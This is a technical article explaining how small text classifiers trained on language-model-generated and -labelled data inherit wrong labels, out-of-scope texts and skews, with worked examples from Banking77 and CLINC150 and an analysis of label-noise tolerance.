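# Inherited errors and biases in small classifiers trained on text that a language model wrote and labelled

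## Training a small classifier on data that a language model wrote and labelled

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, positive and negative reviews, or the several dozen things a customer might want from a bank. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning, in which a model adjusts its parameters until it reproduces the labels on a set of example texts. People used to supply those labels. Since about 2022, it has become common to use a cheaper method in which a large language model, the teacher, writes the example texts, labels them, or does both, and a much smaller model, the student, learns from the result. The student is often a relative of BERT, a network of roughly a hundred million parameters that reads a text and outputs a probability for each class.

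A pseudolabel is a label that a model assigned and that training then treats as correct. Ordinary training does not distinguish correct pseudolabels from incorrect ones, so the student can learn the teacher's mistakes and biases.

### Why builders do it

Labelled examples are scarce where builders most want them. In *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*, Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released Banking77, a collection of 13,083 customer-service queries under 77 intents (an intent is what the customer wants done). They concentrated on settings with only 10 or 30 examples per intent, because commercial systems tend to start small. The working bank chatbot in *Intent Classification for Bank Chatbots through LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) had a basic training set of 10 to 20 examples per intent. In patent classification, the shortage is in the rare classes. *When Does Synthetic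 Patent Data Help?* (2026) gives "Cartilage conduction hearing aids" as a category with only a handful of labelled documents.

Labelling data by hand is slow. After consulting linguists and professional annotators, Ding, Qin and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* that labelling 3,000 movie-review sentences by hand would cost $221 to $300 and take 1,000 minutes. GPT-3 labelled 3,000 sentences for $11.31 in 14 minutes, and wrote 3,000 labelled sentences of its own for $0.91 in four minutes. These prices are for a 2022 model and are out of date, but they explain the early enthusiasm for using language models to produce training data.

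The large model could classify every incoming text itself, but this is slower and much more expensive. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) puts the January 2026 cost of classifying a million IMDB movie reviews at $12.44 with DistilBERT (a compressed BERT), $842.78 with GPT-4o and $1,174.95 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On shorter sentences, the median wait was 98 milliseconds for DistilBERT and 1,394 for Claude. The large models scored a few points higher than DistilBERT on IMDB and a few points lower on a news-topic task. DistilBERT was trained on human labels throughout, 25,000 of them for IMDB, so the comparison shows what a small classifier costs to run but doesn't measure how well one performs when trained on a language model's data.

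This approach can protect privacy in two ways. A company can run a small open model on its own machines, so customers' messages never leave them, and generated training text need not contain any real person's words. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) gives the second as the main reason to generate clinical text, because privacy rules restrict access to real conversations between patients and staff. The protection is weaker if the builder includes real messages as examples in the teacher's prompt.

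### Label first

In the simplest procedure, the builder picks a class, asks the teacher for a text of that class, and stores the text with the class as its label, so no one needs to label it afterwards.

The recipe in this bare form, with no human labels, goes back to *ZeroGen* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2022). Machine-made training text is older. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) traces it back to swapping synonyms and translating sentences into another language and back, and several groups before ZeroGen had fine-tuned a generator on a few real labelled texts before using it to generate more. ZeroGen's teachers were versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and its smallest student had about 7 million. Later work kept the recipe but changed the teacher, to GPT-3 in 2022, GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023, and proprietary models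 in *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026), which cites ZeroGen as precedent and generates reviews for each rare emotion until the class reaches a chosen size.

For sentiment, the ZeroGen program chose "positive" or "negative" with equal probability and put the word into a prompt such as "The movie review in positive sentiment is:", followed by an opening quotation mark. GPT-2 continued the prompt, and the text it produced before the closing quotation mark became a training text. Ye and colleagues generated 200,000 training texts per task.

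Prompts have since become longer. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) first told GPT-3.5-turbo to imagine being an IMDB reviewer, then specified a style, a label and a word limit, and periodically asked for something more diverse. In a second version, they added a few real labelled texts (seed examples) and told the model not to just reword them. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) put ten seed examples in the prompt and had Llama-3 70B write until they had 200 texts for every label, in 11 languages. The same model then checked each text against criteria such as being in the right language, and people reviewed a subset.

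A language model can write examples of a class only if the class label means something by itself, as *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators* (Lee, Pujara and colleagues, 2023) points out. For example, it can write a query for the class "lost card", but the label "yes" gives no indication of what the text should contain.

### Label first, then relabel

Some builders don't trust each generated text to match the label requested in the prompt, so they have a model read and classify the finished text, then replace the original label with the model's classification.

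In *PromptMix*, Sahu, Vechtomova and colleagues (2023) needed to relabel their generated texts because they had set out to make difficult ones. Their prompt gave GPT-3.5-turbo descriptions of four classes, with a couple of examples of each where available, and asked for utterances that belonged, for example, 75% to one class and 25% to another. Such borderline texts can teach a student model where one class stops and the next begins, but they can also fairly easily end up in the wrong class. GPT-3.5-turbo therefore relabelled every text, choosing among the five classes most similar to the text. If its reply did not exactly match a class name, the program used the nearest one.

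Pecher and colleagues' pipeline has a similar check, but it only accepts or rejects a text and never moves it to another class.

### Labelling real text

A bank with years of chat logs can take real, unlabelled messages and use the teacher only to label them. Lee and colleagues call a teacher used this way a "labeler", which predicts the class from the text, and distinguish it from a "generator", which produces the text from the class. *Two Directions for Clinical Data Generation with Large Language Models* (2024) calls these two approaches "data-to-label" and "label-to-data". That project looked for signs of Alzheimer's disease in health records and ranked its data as gold (sentences with expert annotation), silver (real sentences with the model's labels) and bronze (sentences that the model wrote).

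Lee and colleagues note that the pool of text has to resemble what the classifier will process in use, that a new product may have no such pool, and that a random sample from a large pool may contain almost no examples of the rare classes. For example, a bank that wants to recognise reports of a rare kind of fraud could label a hundred thousand messages and find only a dozen.

### What each procedure draws from

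A little notation makes the differences exact. Let x be a text and y its class.

- Real data follow P(x)P(y|x). Customers send each text with some frequency P(x), and P(y|x) is the probability that a given text belongs to a given class. It is near 0 or 1 for a clear query and somewhere between for an ambiguous one.
- Label-first data follow π(y)P_T(x|y). The builder chooses the class proportions π(y), and the teacher supplies P_T(x|y), the texts it writes when asked for class y.
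- Relabelled data follow Q(x)P_T(y|x), where Q(x) is the mix of texts left over from the generation step and P_T(y|x) is the teacher's behaviour as a classifier.
- Real text with a teacher's labels follows P(x)P_T(y|x).

The label-first case hides the most. Its mix of texts, and the labels it implies for each text, come out by Bayes' rule:

Q(x) = Σ_y π(y)P_T(x|y)

Q(y|x) = π(y)P_T(x|y) / Q(x)

Both can differ from their real counterparts, and the builder's choice of π(y) alone can shift the labels. Suppose failed top-ups are nine times as common as top-ups that went through and were then reversed, and customers in both groups are equally likely to make the same vague complaint about missing money. In real traffic, that complaint means a failed top-up 90% of the time. If the builder asks for equal numbers of each class, as ZeroGen did, the figure in the training data is 50%, even if the teacher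 imitates both kinds of customer perfectly. Builders often want rare classes to weigh more, so this distortion may be worth accepting.

Relabelling replaces the implied labels Q(y|x) with labels the teacher assigns by reading each text, without changing the texts. The two sets of labels can disagree even when the same model produces both. Relabelling also changes the class proportions, since some texts move from one class to another.

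Labelling real text leaves P(x) unchanged. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) conclude that labelling real text is in theory the better choice when there is a large pool of it unlabelled, because this avoids the teacher's error about which texts occur at all. (They write P_S for what is P_T here.) That conclusion seems right as long as the pool is a sample of P(x), but last year's chat logs may not be one if the bank has since changed its products.

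A student classifier normally minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log P̂(y|x) over the training set, where P̂(y|x) is the probability that the student gives to the stored label. Kuo, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Not All LLM-Generated Data Are Equal* that as the generated set grows, this average approaches its expected value under Q, the distribution of the generated data, rather than under P, the distribution of real data. Adding more generated data therefore fits the student more closely to Q. The paper's method for correcting the labels makes the strong assumption that good prompting already brings Q(x) close to P(x), for instance by telling the model that it is a journalist writing news articles.

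### Three faults

A **wrong label** puts a text in one class when it belongs in another. Sahu and colleagues give an example from Banking77. GPT-3.5-turbo was asked for a text in the class about age limits, and it wrote a query from a customer asking whether cash machines have a minimum age. But that class covers age limits for opening an account, and the query fits the class for help with cash machines better. On the second pass, the same model moved the query to that class. The label fidelity of a set is the share of its generated texts that belong to the class the builder asked for. All three procedures can produce wrong labels. In label-first generation, the teacher writes a text that doesn't fit the requested class, while in the other two it misclassifies a finished text. Relabelling can also replace a correct label with a wrong one, because it is applied to correctly labelled texts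 too.

An **out-of-scope text** is outside the task's domain or fits none of the task's classes. For example, a teacher asked for a "lost card" query might write "I lost my library card, how do I get a new one?" The term comes from work on deployed chatbots. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) uses it for reasonable requests that fit none of a system's intents, such as "how are my sports teams doing". Crowd workers produced some of the paper's out-of-scope examples by mistake while trying to write for a particular intent, so people who write text to match a given label make this error too.

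Relabelling does not necessarily catch these texts. PromptMix assigns every text to a class, because its program maps even an unexpected reply to the nearest class name. Real chat logs also contain many out-of-scope messages, and a teacher that must choose among 77 intents will assign one of them to each message. The remedy at this stage is to include a "none of these" option.

A **skewed or stereotyped set** is harder to spot, because every text in it may have the right label. PromptMix's seed examples for the age-limit class were a parent's questions: "Can I get an account for my son?" and "Can my teenager have an account?" Without the instruction to mix classes, GPT-3.5-turbo produced four queries, and three of them asked about an "age restriction" or a "minimum age requirement", which is a bank's vocabulary more than a parent's. Four queries are weak evidence, but a thousand worded that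 way would give a student model few examples of how parents ask. The skew can also be social, for example if every customer who asks about an overdraft is a student and every investor is a man. When a teacher model's social biases pass through its generated data to the model trained on that data, this is called bias inheritance.

This fault arises when the language model writes the text, so relabelling does not remove it. Labelling real text avoids it, except for any skew already in that text.

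### Gold labels, scores and embeddings

Builders test a student by comparing its answers with gold labels, which people have assigned or checked. The 2024 bank-chatbot project used about 300 real queries from the live system, each labelled with an intent by a human annotator. Gold labels can be wrong, particularly for things like humour or sarcasm on which people disagree, but unlike pseudolabels they are independent of the teacher. Ye and colleagues had no real validation data by design, so they chose among versions of their student using a held-back tenth of the generated set. A student's score on such data measures its agreement with the teacher, including the teacher's mistakes.

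Accuracy is the share of texts for which the student's answer matches the gold label. It can be high even when the student ignores rare classes. If 290 of 300 test queries are routine and 10 report fraud, a student that labels every query routine has an accuracy of 96.7%.

Macro-F1 reveals this failure because it gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of the student's assignments to a class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's texts that the student finds. The student above has an F1 of about 98% on routine queries and zero on fraud, so its macro-F1 is about 49%.

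An embedding is a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Sahu and colleagues used cosine similarity to pick the five candidate classes for relabelling. An embedding can also be the student's input. Casanueva and colleagues left the embedding model unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it, which took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

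## How wrong labels and out-of-scope texts enter during generation

In basic label-first generation, no step checks whether a text fits the class the builder asked for. Most mismatches happen because the classes are similar and the prompt includes little about how they differ, but sampling settings and safety training also cause some.

### Why a text misses its class

Banking77 has separate classes for topping up an account by card, failed top-ups, pending top-ups and the charge for topping up by card. Customers use the words "top up" and "card" in all of them, and Casanueva and colleagues acknowledged that some of the dataset's intents partly overlap. A customer whose card top-up failed is also writing about topping up by card, and the message belongs under "failed" only because that class exists and fits better. The meaning of each class therefore depends partly on which other classes exist.

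Shared words also cause errors in classifiers trained on human labels. *Visual Analytics for Fine-grained Text Classification Models and Datasets* (2024) examined three requests for a spare card that a BERT model trained on Banking77's own queries had put in the class for top-up charges. In all three, the word "card" had pushed the model towards the wrong class.

The usual generation prompt describes one class and leaves out similar classes. *Data Augmentation for Intent Classification with Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (Sahu, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) used a typical prompt, which stated that the following sentences belong to the same category, named the category, listed ten real examples and left an eleventh blank. For "music likeness", the class for telling a music player that you like a song, GPT-3's completions included "save preference on my profile", "i am a lover of painting"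 and "i dislike classical music". Each keeps only part of what the ten examples express (saving, loving or music). The line about painting fits no class in a music player, so the same process produces both wrong labels and out-of-scope texts.

Castillo-López, Lombard and colleagues (2026), in *How DDAIR you?*, also blame missing information about other intents. In their example, a language model that was supposed to write a question about which countries a bank supports wrote one closer to the class about where the bank's cards work.

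Listing every class in the prompt failed badly as a way to keep texts in the requested class when Sahu and colleagues tried it in 2022. They gave Curie, a mid-sized GPT-3 model, the names of 150 intents and one example each from a random few, and only 28% of the texts it wrote fitted the class they were for. Replacing the random examples with all ten examples of the requested class raised the share to only 34%. They concluded that GPT-3 couldn't handle so long a list. Current models read much longer prompts, so I would not expect that failure to carry over, but a short list of the nearest classes is still the safer design. Castillo-López and colleagues do something close to this. When a text drifts towards another intent, their second prompt names that intent and asks for a rewrite. The share of drifting texts fell after each rewrite, although the same embedding test that triggered the rewrites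 also measured the improvement.

Sampling temperature is the builder's main control over variety. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, drawing it at random from a list of candidates. If candidate i has score z_i, its probability at temperature τ is:

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j/τ)

If one candidate word scores 2 points above another, it is about 7 times as likely to be picked at a temperature of τ = 1, 55 times at τ = 0.5 and 4 times at τ = 1.5. At higher temperatures the model therefore picks unlikely words more often. These change what the sentence says, and sometimes the result falls outside the intended class.

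With every size of GPT-3 that Sahu and colleagues tried, fewer texts fitted their class as the temperature rose. Yet the student classifiers were most accurate when trained on texts generated at a temperature of around 1.0, because at low temperatures the model tended to copy its examples or repeat itself. The trade-off looks weaker in *Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (Delos Reyes, Douglas and Kitamoto, 2026), in which Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, wrote tweets about earthquakes, each with a set location and level of damage. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.4 changed the correctness of the labels only a little and the variety of the texts a lot. This result may not carry over to intents that are close in meaning, because the location check only looks for the place name in the tweet, which the model can copy from the prompt at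 any temperature. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026) notes that texts written to resemble existing data often stay much alike even at a high temperature.

Safety training can also cause wrong labels, by leading a model to write about abuse instead of writing an abusive comment. Warke, Hasibi and colleagues (2025), in *PromptAug*, prompted Llama-2-7B and a Mistral model for social media comments in six classes of conflict, from teasing to threats. Some of the texts generated as "harassment" were advice on dealing with harassment, or a victim's plea to be left alone. Prompts that began "As a social media user" often produced advice, while asking for comments "directed at other users" worked better. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and newer models may respond differently, but a classifier trained on such texts could flag the people who complain about abuse.

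### GPT-3 and GPT-J on four sets of intents

Sahu and colleagues measured how these misses affect the student. They kept ten real examples of each intent and had a language model write enough new ones to match the intent's size in the full dataset, which for CLINC150 meant 90 new texts per intent. The teachers were four sizes of GPT-3 (Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, from smallest to largest) and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The student was BERT-large, which has 340 million parameters.

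The four datasets differ in how similar their classes are. CLINC150, which Larson and colleagues released with their work on out-of-scope queries, has 150 intents across ten domains. SNIPS has seven clearly distinct commands for a smart speaker. HWU64 has 64 intents across many domains, but some are similar, such as "play music" and "music likeness". Banking77 has 77 intents in one domain.

The study judged the generated texts with an oracle, a classifier trained on the full human-labelled data and used in place of a human reviewer. Label fidelity was the share of texts that the oracle assigned to the intended class. In another condition, the oracle's label replaced the original one on every generated text. The table gives the student's percentage accuracy on real test queries, averaged over ten runs. The two middle columns use texts from Davinci.

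| Dataset | Ten real examples per intent | With generated texts | With generated texts, oracle's labels | Full human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 90.3 | 94.1 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| SNIPS | 89.7 | 95.8 | 97.0 | 98.6 |
| HWU64 | 81.4 | 82.8 | 89.5 | 92.8 |
| Banking77 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 88.9 | 93.7 |

Adding generated texts raised accuracy by about 4 points on CLINC150, 6 on SNIPS and little more than 1 on HWU64. On Banking77 the gain was a quarter of a point, well within the variation between runs. Texts from smaller teachers lowered accuracy on Banking77, with Ada's cutting it from 83.4% to 79.3%.

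The oracle's labels raised the Banking77 score to 88.9% with Davinci's texts and to 88.5% with Ada's. With the same labeller, the gap between the two teachers shrank from more than 4 points to less than half a point. Ada's sentences were evidently almost as useful as Davinci's, and most of the damage came from their labels. But the oracle had learned from about 9,000 human-labelled banking queries, which a builder with ten examples per class doesn't have. Its labels added knowledge from that data as well as correcting mistakes, so the jump may overstate how much the corrections alone helped.

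The worst class in Banking77 was "topping_up_by_card". The oracle accepted only 33% of Davinci's texts for it and most often moved the rest to the classes for failed top-ups and top-up charges. One rejected text was "My last attempt to top up didn't seem to work, any success?" In HWU64 the worst class was "music likeness", where the oracle accepted 50% of the texts. Davinci wrote requests for that class such as "play a song with the word honey". Some texts fit two classes, such as one in which a customer lists the cards they have tried and says none worked, which is about both topping up by card and a failed top-up.

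Could the oracle itself be to blame for the 33%? A model with the full training data gets 93.7% of real Banking77 test queries right, and *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) notes that other researchers have criticised some of the dataset's gold labels. Let f be the true fidelity, a the chance that the oracle accepts a text that fits, and b the chance that it accepts one that doesn't. The measured fidelity is then:

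af + b(1 − f)

If the oracle recognised only 70% of the texts that fit this difficult class and wrongly accepted 2% of the others, a reading of 33% would mean a true fidelity of about 46%. More than half the texts would still not belong in the class.

In the study, fifteen volunteers also tried to tell GPT-generated sentences from human ones. They looked at groups of five sentences with the same intent and tried to spot one that GPT-3 had written, if there was one. They failed more often with larger models and lower temperatures, which matches the pattern in the oracle's scores. But this tests whether a sentence looks human, so a fluent query about a failed top-up could pass even if it were labelled with the wrong intent.

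GPT-3 could tell similar classes apart better than its generated texts suggested. Sahu and colleagues took three close intents from each of HWU64 and Banking77, put ten examples of all three in one prompt, and asked Davinci to classify real queries. It got 86.4% right on HWU64 and 78.8% on Banking77, better than a BERT-large student trained on the same examples but worse than one trained on the full data. The team's ServiceNow blog post, *Data augmentation for intent classification with off-the-shelf large language models*, concludes that GPT can learn the difference between close intents from examples of them.

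They then used this classifier as a filter, discarding generated texts it did not assign to the intended class. Fidelity rose from 60.3% to 72.5% on HWU64 and from 57.3% to 65.5% on Banking77. For HWU64, the pool shrank from 468 texts to 371. These figures imply that the filter removed 84 of the 186 mismatched texts, fewer than half, and only 13 of the 282 good ones. Using the filter also requires knowing in advance which classes the teacher confuses, and the test measured only fidelity, not whether a student did better when trained on the filtered texts.

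### What out-of-scope texts do to the student

CLINC150 includes queries that fit none of its 150 intents and labels them "out of scope". Out-of-scope recall is the share of these queries that the student labels correctly. It was 50.2% when the student was trained on ten real examples per intent. After Sahu and colleagues added generated texts, it fell to between 21.7% (with Ada as the teacher) and 27.4% (with Davinci), while accuracy on in-scope queries rose with every teacher.

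The test set has 4,500 in-scope queries and 1,000 out-of-scope ones. With Davinci's texts, the student wrongly classified about 726 of the out-of-scope queries as in-scope, up from about 498. Its accuracy on all 5,500 queries fell from 83.0% to 81.9%, even though its in-scope accuracy rose by almost 4 points. A builder who tests on in-scope queries alone would see only the improvement.

The damage comes from the way cross-entropy training treats a text in the wrong place. The student gives each class k a score z_k and turns the scores into probabilities p_k. For a text stored under class c, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is:

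∂L/∂z_k = p_k − 1 if k = c, and p_k otherwise

Training moves the scores in the opposite direction to this slope. If "i am a lover of painting" is labelled "music likeness", each pass raises the score for "music likeness" and lowers all the others, including "out of scope". The score for "out of scope" is pushed down most when the student had correctly given that label a high probability. Because similar texts have similar representations inside the network, the change also affects other remarks about things people love. After enough such examples, the student assigns an intent to a whole range of texts that should have none.

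Some classifiers have no out-of-scope label and instead reject a query when the highest class probability falls below a threshold. The same training raises that probability on off-topic texts, so these classifiers also wrongly accept more of them.

Class balance may also explain part of the fall. Generation increased the in-scope training texts from 1,500 to 15,000, while the out-of-scope class had at most 100 examples and got no new ones, which would make the student more likely to predict an intent. EDA, which swaps, inserts and deletes words in real queries, provides a good control because it added the same number of in-scope texts, and recall fell only to 43.8%. Full human data, with 15,000 in-scope texts, gave 42.9%. Balance therefore seems to account for 6 or 7 points of the fall, and the content of the generated texts for most of the remaining 16 to 21.

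A second experiment supports this. When the researchers generated texts for only one of CLINC150's ten domains at a time and used full human data for the rest, out-of-scope recall fell from 39.1% to between 34.4% and 37.5%. When they repeated the real examples to fill out the dataset instead of generating text, recall was 40.2%. Lower sampling temperatures, which keep generated texts closer to the examples, also gave higher recall.

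When the oracle relabelled the generated texts, recall in the main experiment returned to between 40.1% and 43.9%. The oracle had moved many of the texts to "out of scope", which removed them from the real intents and also gave the student far more examples of what to reject. The study doesn't separate these two effects. Off-topic examples can help by themselves when they are labelled correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) used language models to write off-topic texts as examples for a classifier to reject, and this improved detection across nine pairs of datasets.

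### Teachers of 2025 and 2026

Newer measurements of the miss rate range from 2% to well over half, depending on the teacher, the task and the counting method.

The earthquake project by Delos Reyes and colleagues is among the worst cases. On the first attempt, only about 30% to 80% of Gemma 3 1B's tweets passed each check, depending on the earthquake and the check. Damage level was harder to get right than location in four of the six earthquakes. A tweet passed the damage check if the five most similar real tweets pointed to the intended level. A larger Gemma model had labelled those real tweets, so some of the failures may be errors in the check.

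Castillo-López and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B, which were already old in 2026, on Banking77 and CLINC150. They counted a text as a miss if its embedding was closer to the average of another intent's seed examples than to the average of its own. Fewer than 20% of Mistral's texts were misses on either dataset, and the share fell as the prompt included more examples. The share was over 40% on a set of conversations with a hospital receptionist robot, even though that set has only eight intents, which are broad acts such as "inform", "request" and "suggest". An embedding mostly reflects what a text is about, and a patient can inform, request or suggest on the same subject, so the measure may account for part of that figure.

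The problem persists with more recent teacher models. In *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Schindler and Ruz (2026) found texts from Gemini 3 Flash in regions of embedding space that belong to other classes.

The best figure comes from *FormalRx* (2026), a project on translating mathematics into formal language. Its pipeline generates faulty statements, each labelled with one of 28 kinds of error. People checked 200 statements and found 196 (98%) correctly labelled. Most of the inconsistencies were between similar categories, as with GPT-3. A model in the pipeline also checks and corrects the labels, so 98% is probably higher than the accuracy of the teacher's first labels.

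Recent models also still confuse some of Banking77's classes when they label finished texts. In *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), the stronger of two language models classified "How do I locate my card?" as a report of a lost card. The gold label is "card_arrival", because the dataset groups such questions with those from customers waiting for a new card. Many people would agree with the model. The boundary is a convention of the dataset, and a more capable teacher cannot work it out from the class names, though a simple classifier that looked up similar training examples got it right. Language models can also assign labels that are not in the list of classes. In *TRACER* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented seven labels, including "pause_music", when it labelled CLINC150.

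Some recent successes come from tasks without similar classes. Pecher and colleagues limited their intent task to ten common, distinct intents to prevent overlaps in meaning, so their good results with Llama-3 70B are weak evidence of how it would handle a bank's top-up classes. None of these studies repeats the 2022 oracle test on those classes with a 2026 teacher. Most likely, current teachers make far fewer errors than GPT-3 did, and their remaining errors still occur mainly between similar classes, especially where the boundary depends on a convention that the prompt doesn't explain.

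### Measuring fidelity before training

A builder rarely has an oracle, since anyone with enough human-labelled data for one could train the student on that data instead. A practical alternative is to read a random sample of the generated texts before training.

The reader should see the text and the class definitions but not the requested label, which would sway their judgement. They also need the options "none of these", to catch out-of-scope texts, and "more than one fits", to identify overlapping classes that the builder may need to redefine or merge. The sample should come from the final set, after any filtering.

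Suppose 24 of 200 texts turn out to be wrong. The estimated error rate is 12%, and fidelity is 88%. The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200) ≈ 0.045

The true error rate is therefore probably between 7.5% and 16.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many texts. This formula works poorly when there are few errors, so the Wilson interval is a better choice in that case. For the 196 correct labels out of 200 in *FormalRx*, that interval puts fidelity between about 95% and 99%.

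People disagree about some texts, which limits how precise the estimate can be. When two researchers independently labelled a sample of the conflict comments from Warke and colleagues, they agreed on only 67%. A second reader is worthwhile for classes like sarcasm and teasing, because the error rate a single reader finds may partly reflect that reader's taste.

A language model can check whether texts match their labels more cheaply than human readers can. *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which warns that generated labels are often unfaithful to the text, used one to score how well 10,000 course reviews supported their labels. On two human-labelled collections, the model's judgements agreed with the human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is high enough to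 find suspicious texts, but too low to replace a human estimate of fidelity.

High overall fidelity can hide a class with very low fidelity. In a set like Banking77 with equal numbers of texts in each class, if 76 classes have a fidelity of 98% and one has 33%, overall fidelity is still 97%. A random sample of 200 would include two or three texts from the bad class, too few for their errors to stand out from those in other classes. The *FormalRx* check had the same weakness, with about seven texts per category. Even if all seven are right, the true error rate in that category could be as high as 35%.

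In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling product information in online shops, an expert reviewed 400 cases in which the pipeline's label matched the majority vote of several language models, and overturned 12 of them (3%). The expert overturned 5.0% of the "unknown" labels, 2.2% of the "correct" labels and none of the 58 "incorrect" labels. Because there were so few "incorrect" cases, the true error rate for that label could still be as high as about 5%.

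A two-stage check keeps the work manageable for 77 classes. The builder first reads ten texts from each class, 770 in all, which takes a little over four hours at the 20 seconds per sentence implied by Ding and colleagues' estimate for human labelling. Any class with two or more errors then gets a larger sample. A class as bad as "topping_up_by_card" would almost certainly fail the first stage, while a class with a 5% error rate would fail about 9% of the time. If all 77 classes had a 5% error rate, six or seven would get a larger sample unnecessarily. Classes whose names share words warrant the larger sample from the start.

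The reader should also record where each misplaced text belongs, because the fix depends on it. If ten errors all belong in "top_up_failed", the generator needs a better prompt with examples from that class. Texts that fit no class need an out-of-scope label or a stricter description of the domain.

Generated texts need variety as well as fidelity to their labels, as the temperature results already suggest. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, a language model scored 16,000 generated patent texts, and its scores for how well they fitted their labels correlated at 0.58 with the resulting classifiers' F1. This was the most informative of the scores, but the authors point out that a set of near-identical texts could score well on every one and still train a weak classifier. A builder who raises fidelity by lowering the temperature or discarding every unusual text should therefore check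 that the remaining texts still vary.

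## Why a student averages out some teacher mistakes and copies others

When two teachers each mislabel 10% of texts, one's student can make almost none of its teacher's mistakes while the other's makes more mistakes than its teacher did. The difference depends on whether the teacher's errors fall at random across all texts or are systematic, meaning that the teacher repeats them on the same kind of text.

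The student represents similar texts in similar ways, so it has to make similar predictions for them. Suppose n training texts share a representation and n_c of them have the label c. Cross-entropy over those texts is lowest when the student gives class c the probability n_c/n. Since the student predicts the most probable class, it learns the most common label for each kind of text.

### How much scattered error a student can tolerate

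Suppose the teacher replaces the correct label with probability η and picks each of the other K − 1 classes equally often. Researchers call this symmetric noise. If p_k is the true probability that a text belongs to class k, the probability that its stored label is k is:

p̃_k = (1 − η)p_k + η(1 − p_k)/(K − 1) = η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1))p_k

The term η/(K − 1) is the same for every class. As long as the bracket multiplying p_k is positive, the class with the highest true probability is also the most common stored label. That holds when:

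η < (K − 1)/K

If the teacher's mistakes are spread randomly and evenly over the wrong classes, the correct label remains the most common one among similar texts until the error rate reaches 50% for two classes, or 98.7% for the 77 classes of Banking77. If 90% of the labels in a 77-class task were wrong, the correct label would appear on 10% of similar texts and each wrong one on only about 1.2%. The student would need a lot of data to detect that difference, though. Among 20 similar texts, about two would have the correct label, and on average one or two wrong classes would also appear at least twice by chance.

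*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proved the same limit for any loss function whose values over the K possible labels sum to a constant. With such a loss, symmetric noise only rescales the average loss and adds a constant, so the same student has the lowest average loss with or without the noise. Mean absolute error has this property, but cross-entropy doesn't. A student trained with cross-entropy must therefore be flexible enough to reproduce the label frequencies for each kind of text.

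Some simple students don't average out even random labelling mistakes. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, simulated a two-class task in which one class was nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30% of the training labels at random. With more data, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine got close to the lowest possible error rate, 7%. Linear discriminant analysis, which a builder might run on embeddings, stayed well above that rate. The paper proves that this method usually fails under random noise unless the classes are equally common.

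With two classes and symmetric noise, learning also slows as the noise rate η approaches 50%. A classifier's excess error is the difference between its error rate and that of the best possible classifier. Cannings and colleagues showed that, in this setting, the excess error on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2η) times the excess error on noisy ones. That factor is 1.25 at 10% noise, 2.5 at 30% and 10 at 45%.

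### When the errors fall on one kind of text

If the wrong labels all go to the same class, the limit drops to 50% however many classes there are, because the correct label is then the most common only while 1 − η > η. For noise that depends on the class, Ghosh and colleagues required every wrong label to be rarer than the correct one within each class. *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) states this more simply, saying that correct labels must generally remain the majority of the class.

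A student can copy errors that depend on the text even when most labels are correct, because a class that is 90% correct overall can contain one kind of text that the teacher usually gets wrong. Suppose 14% of a bank's queries ask where a new card is. The correct label is "card arrival", but the teacher labels 70% of these queries "lost card" and gets everything else right, so it errs on 0.14 × 0.70 = 9.8% of all queries. A student that learns the most common label for these queries labels them all "lost card" and errs on 14% of all queries.

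The table compares this teacher with one that mislabels 10% of texts, with the errors scattered evenly. It assumes that the student gives the majority label among similar training texts, and that each text has only one plausible wrong class.

| Similar texts behind each answer | Student's error, scattered mistakes | Student's error, concentrated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 11.0% |
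| 5 | 0.9% | 11.7% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 12.9% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 14% |

More data therefore helps the first student and harms the second. The switch is abrupt. If the teacher mislabelled 40% of the card queries instead of 70%, it would mislabel 5.6% of all queries, but a student with enough data would mislabel none. The student would also learn the correct label if the teacher still mislabelled 70% of card queries but spread the wrong labels evenly over ten classes, since each wrong label would appear on 7% of card queries and the correct one on 30%.

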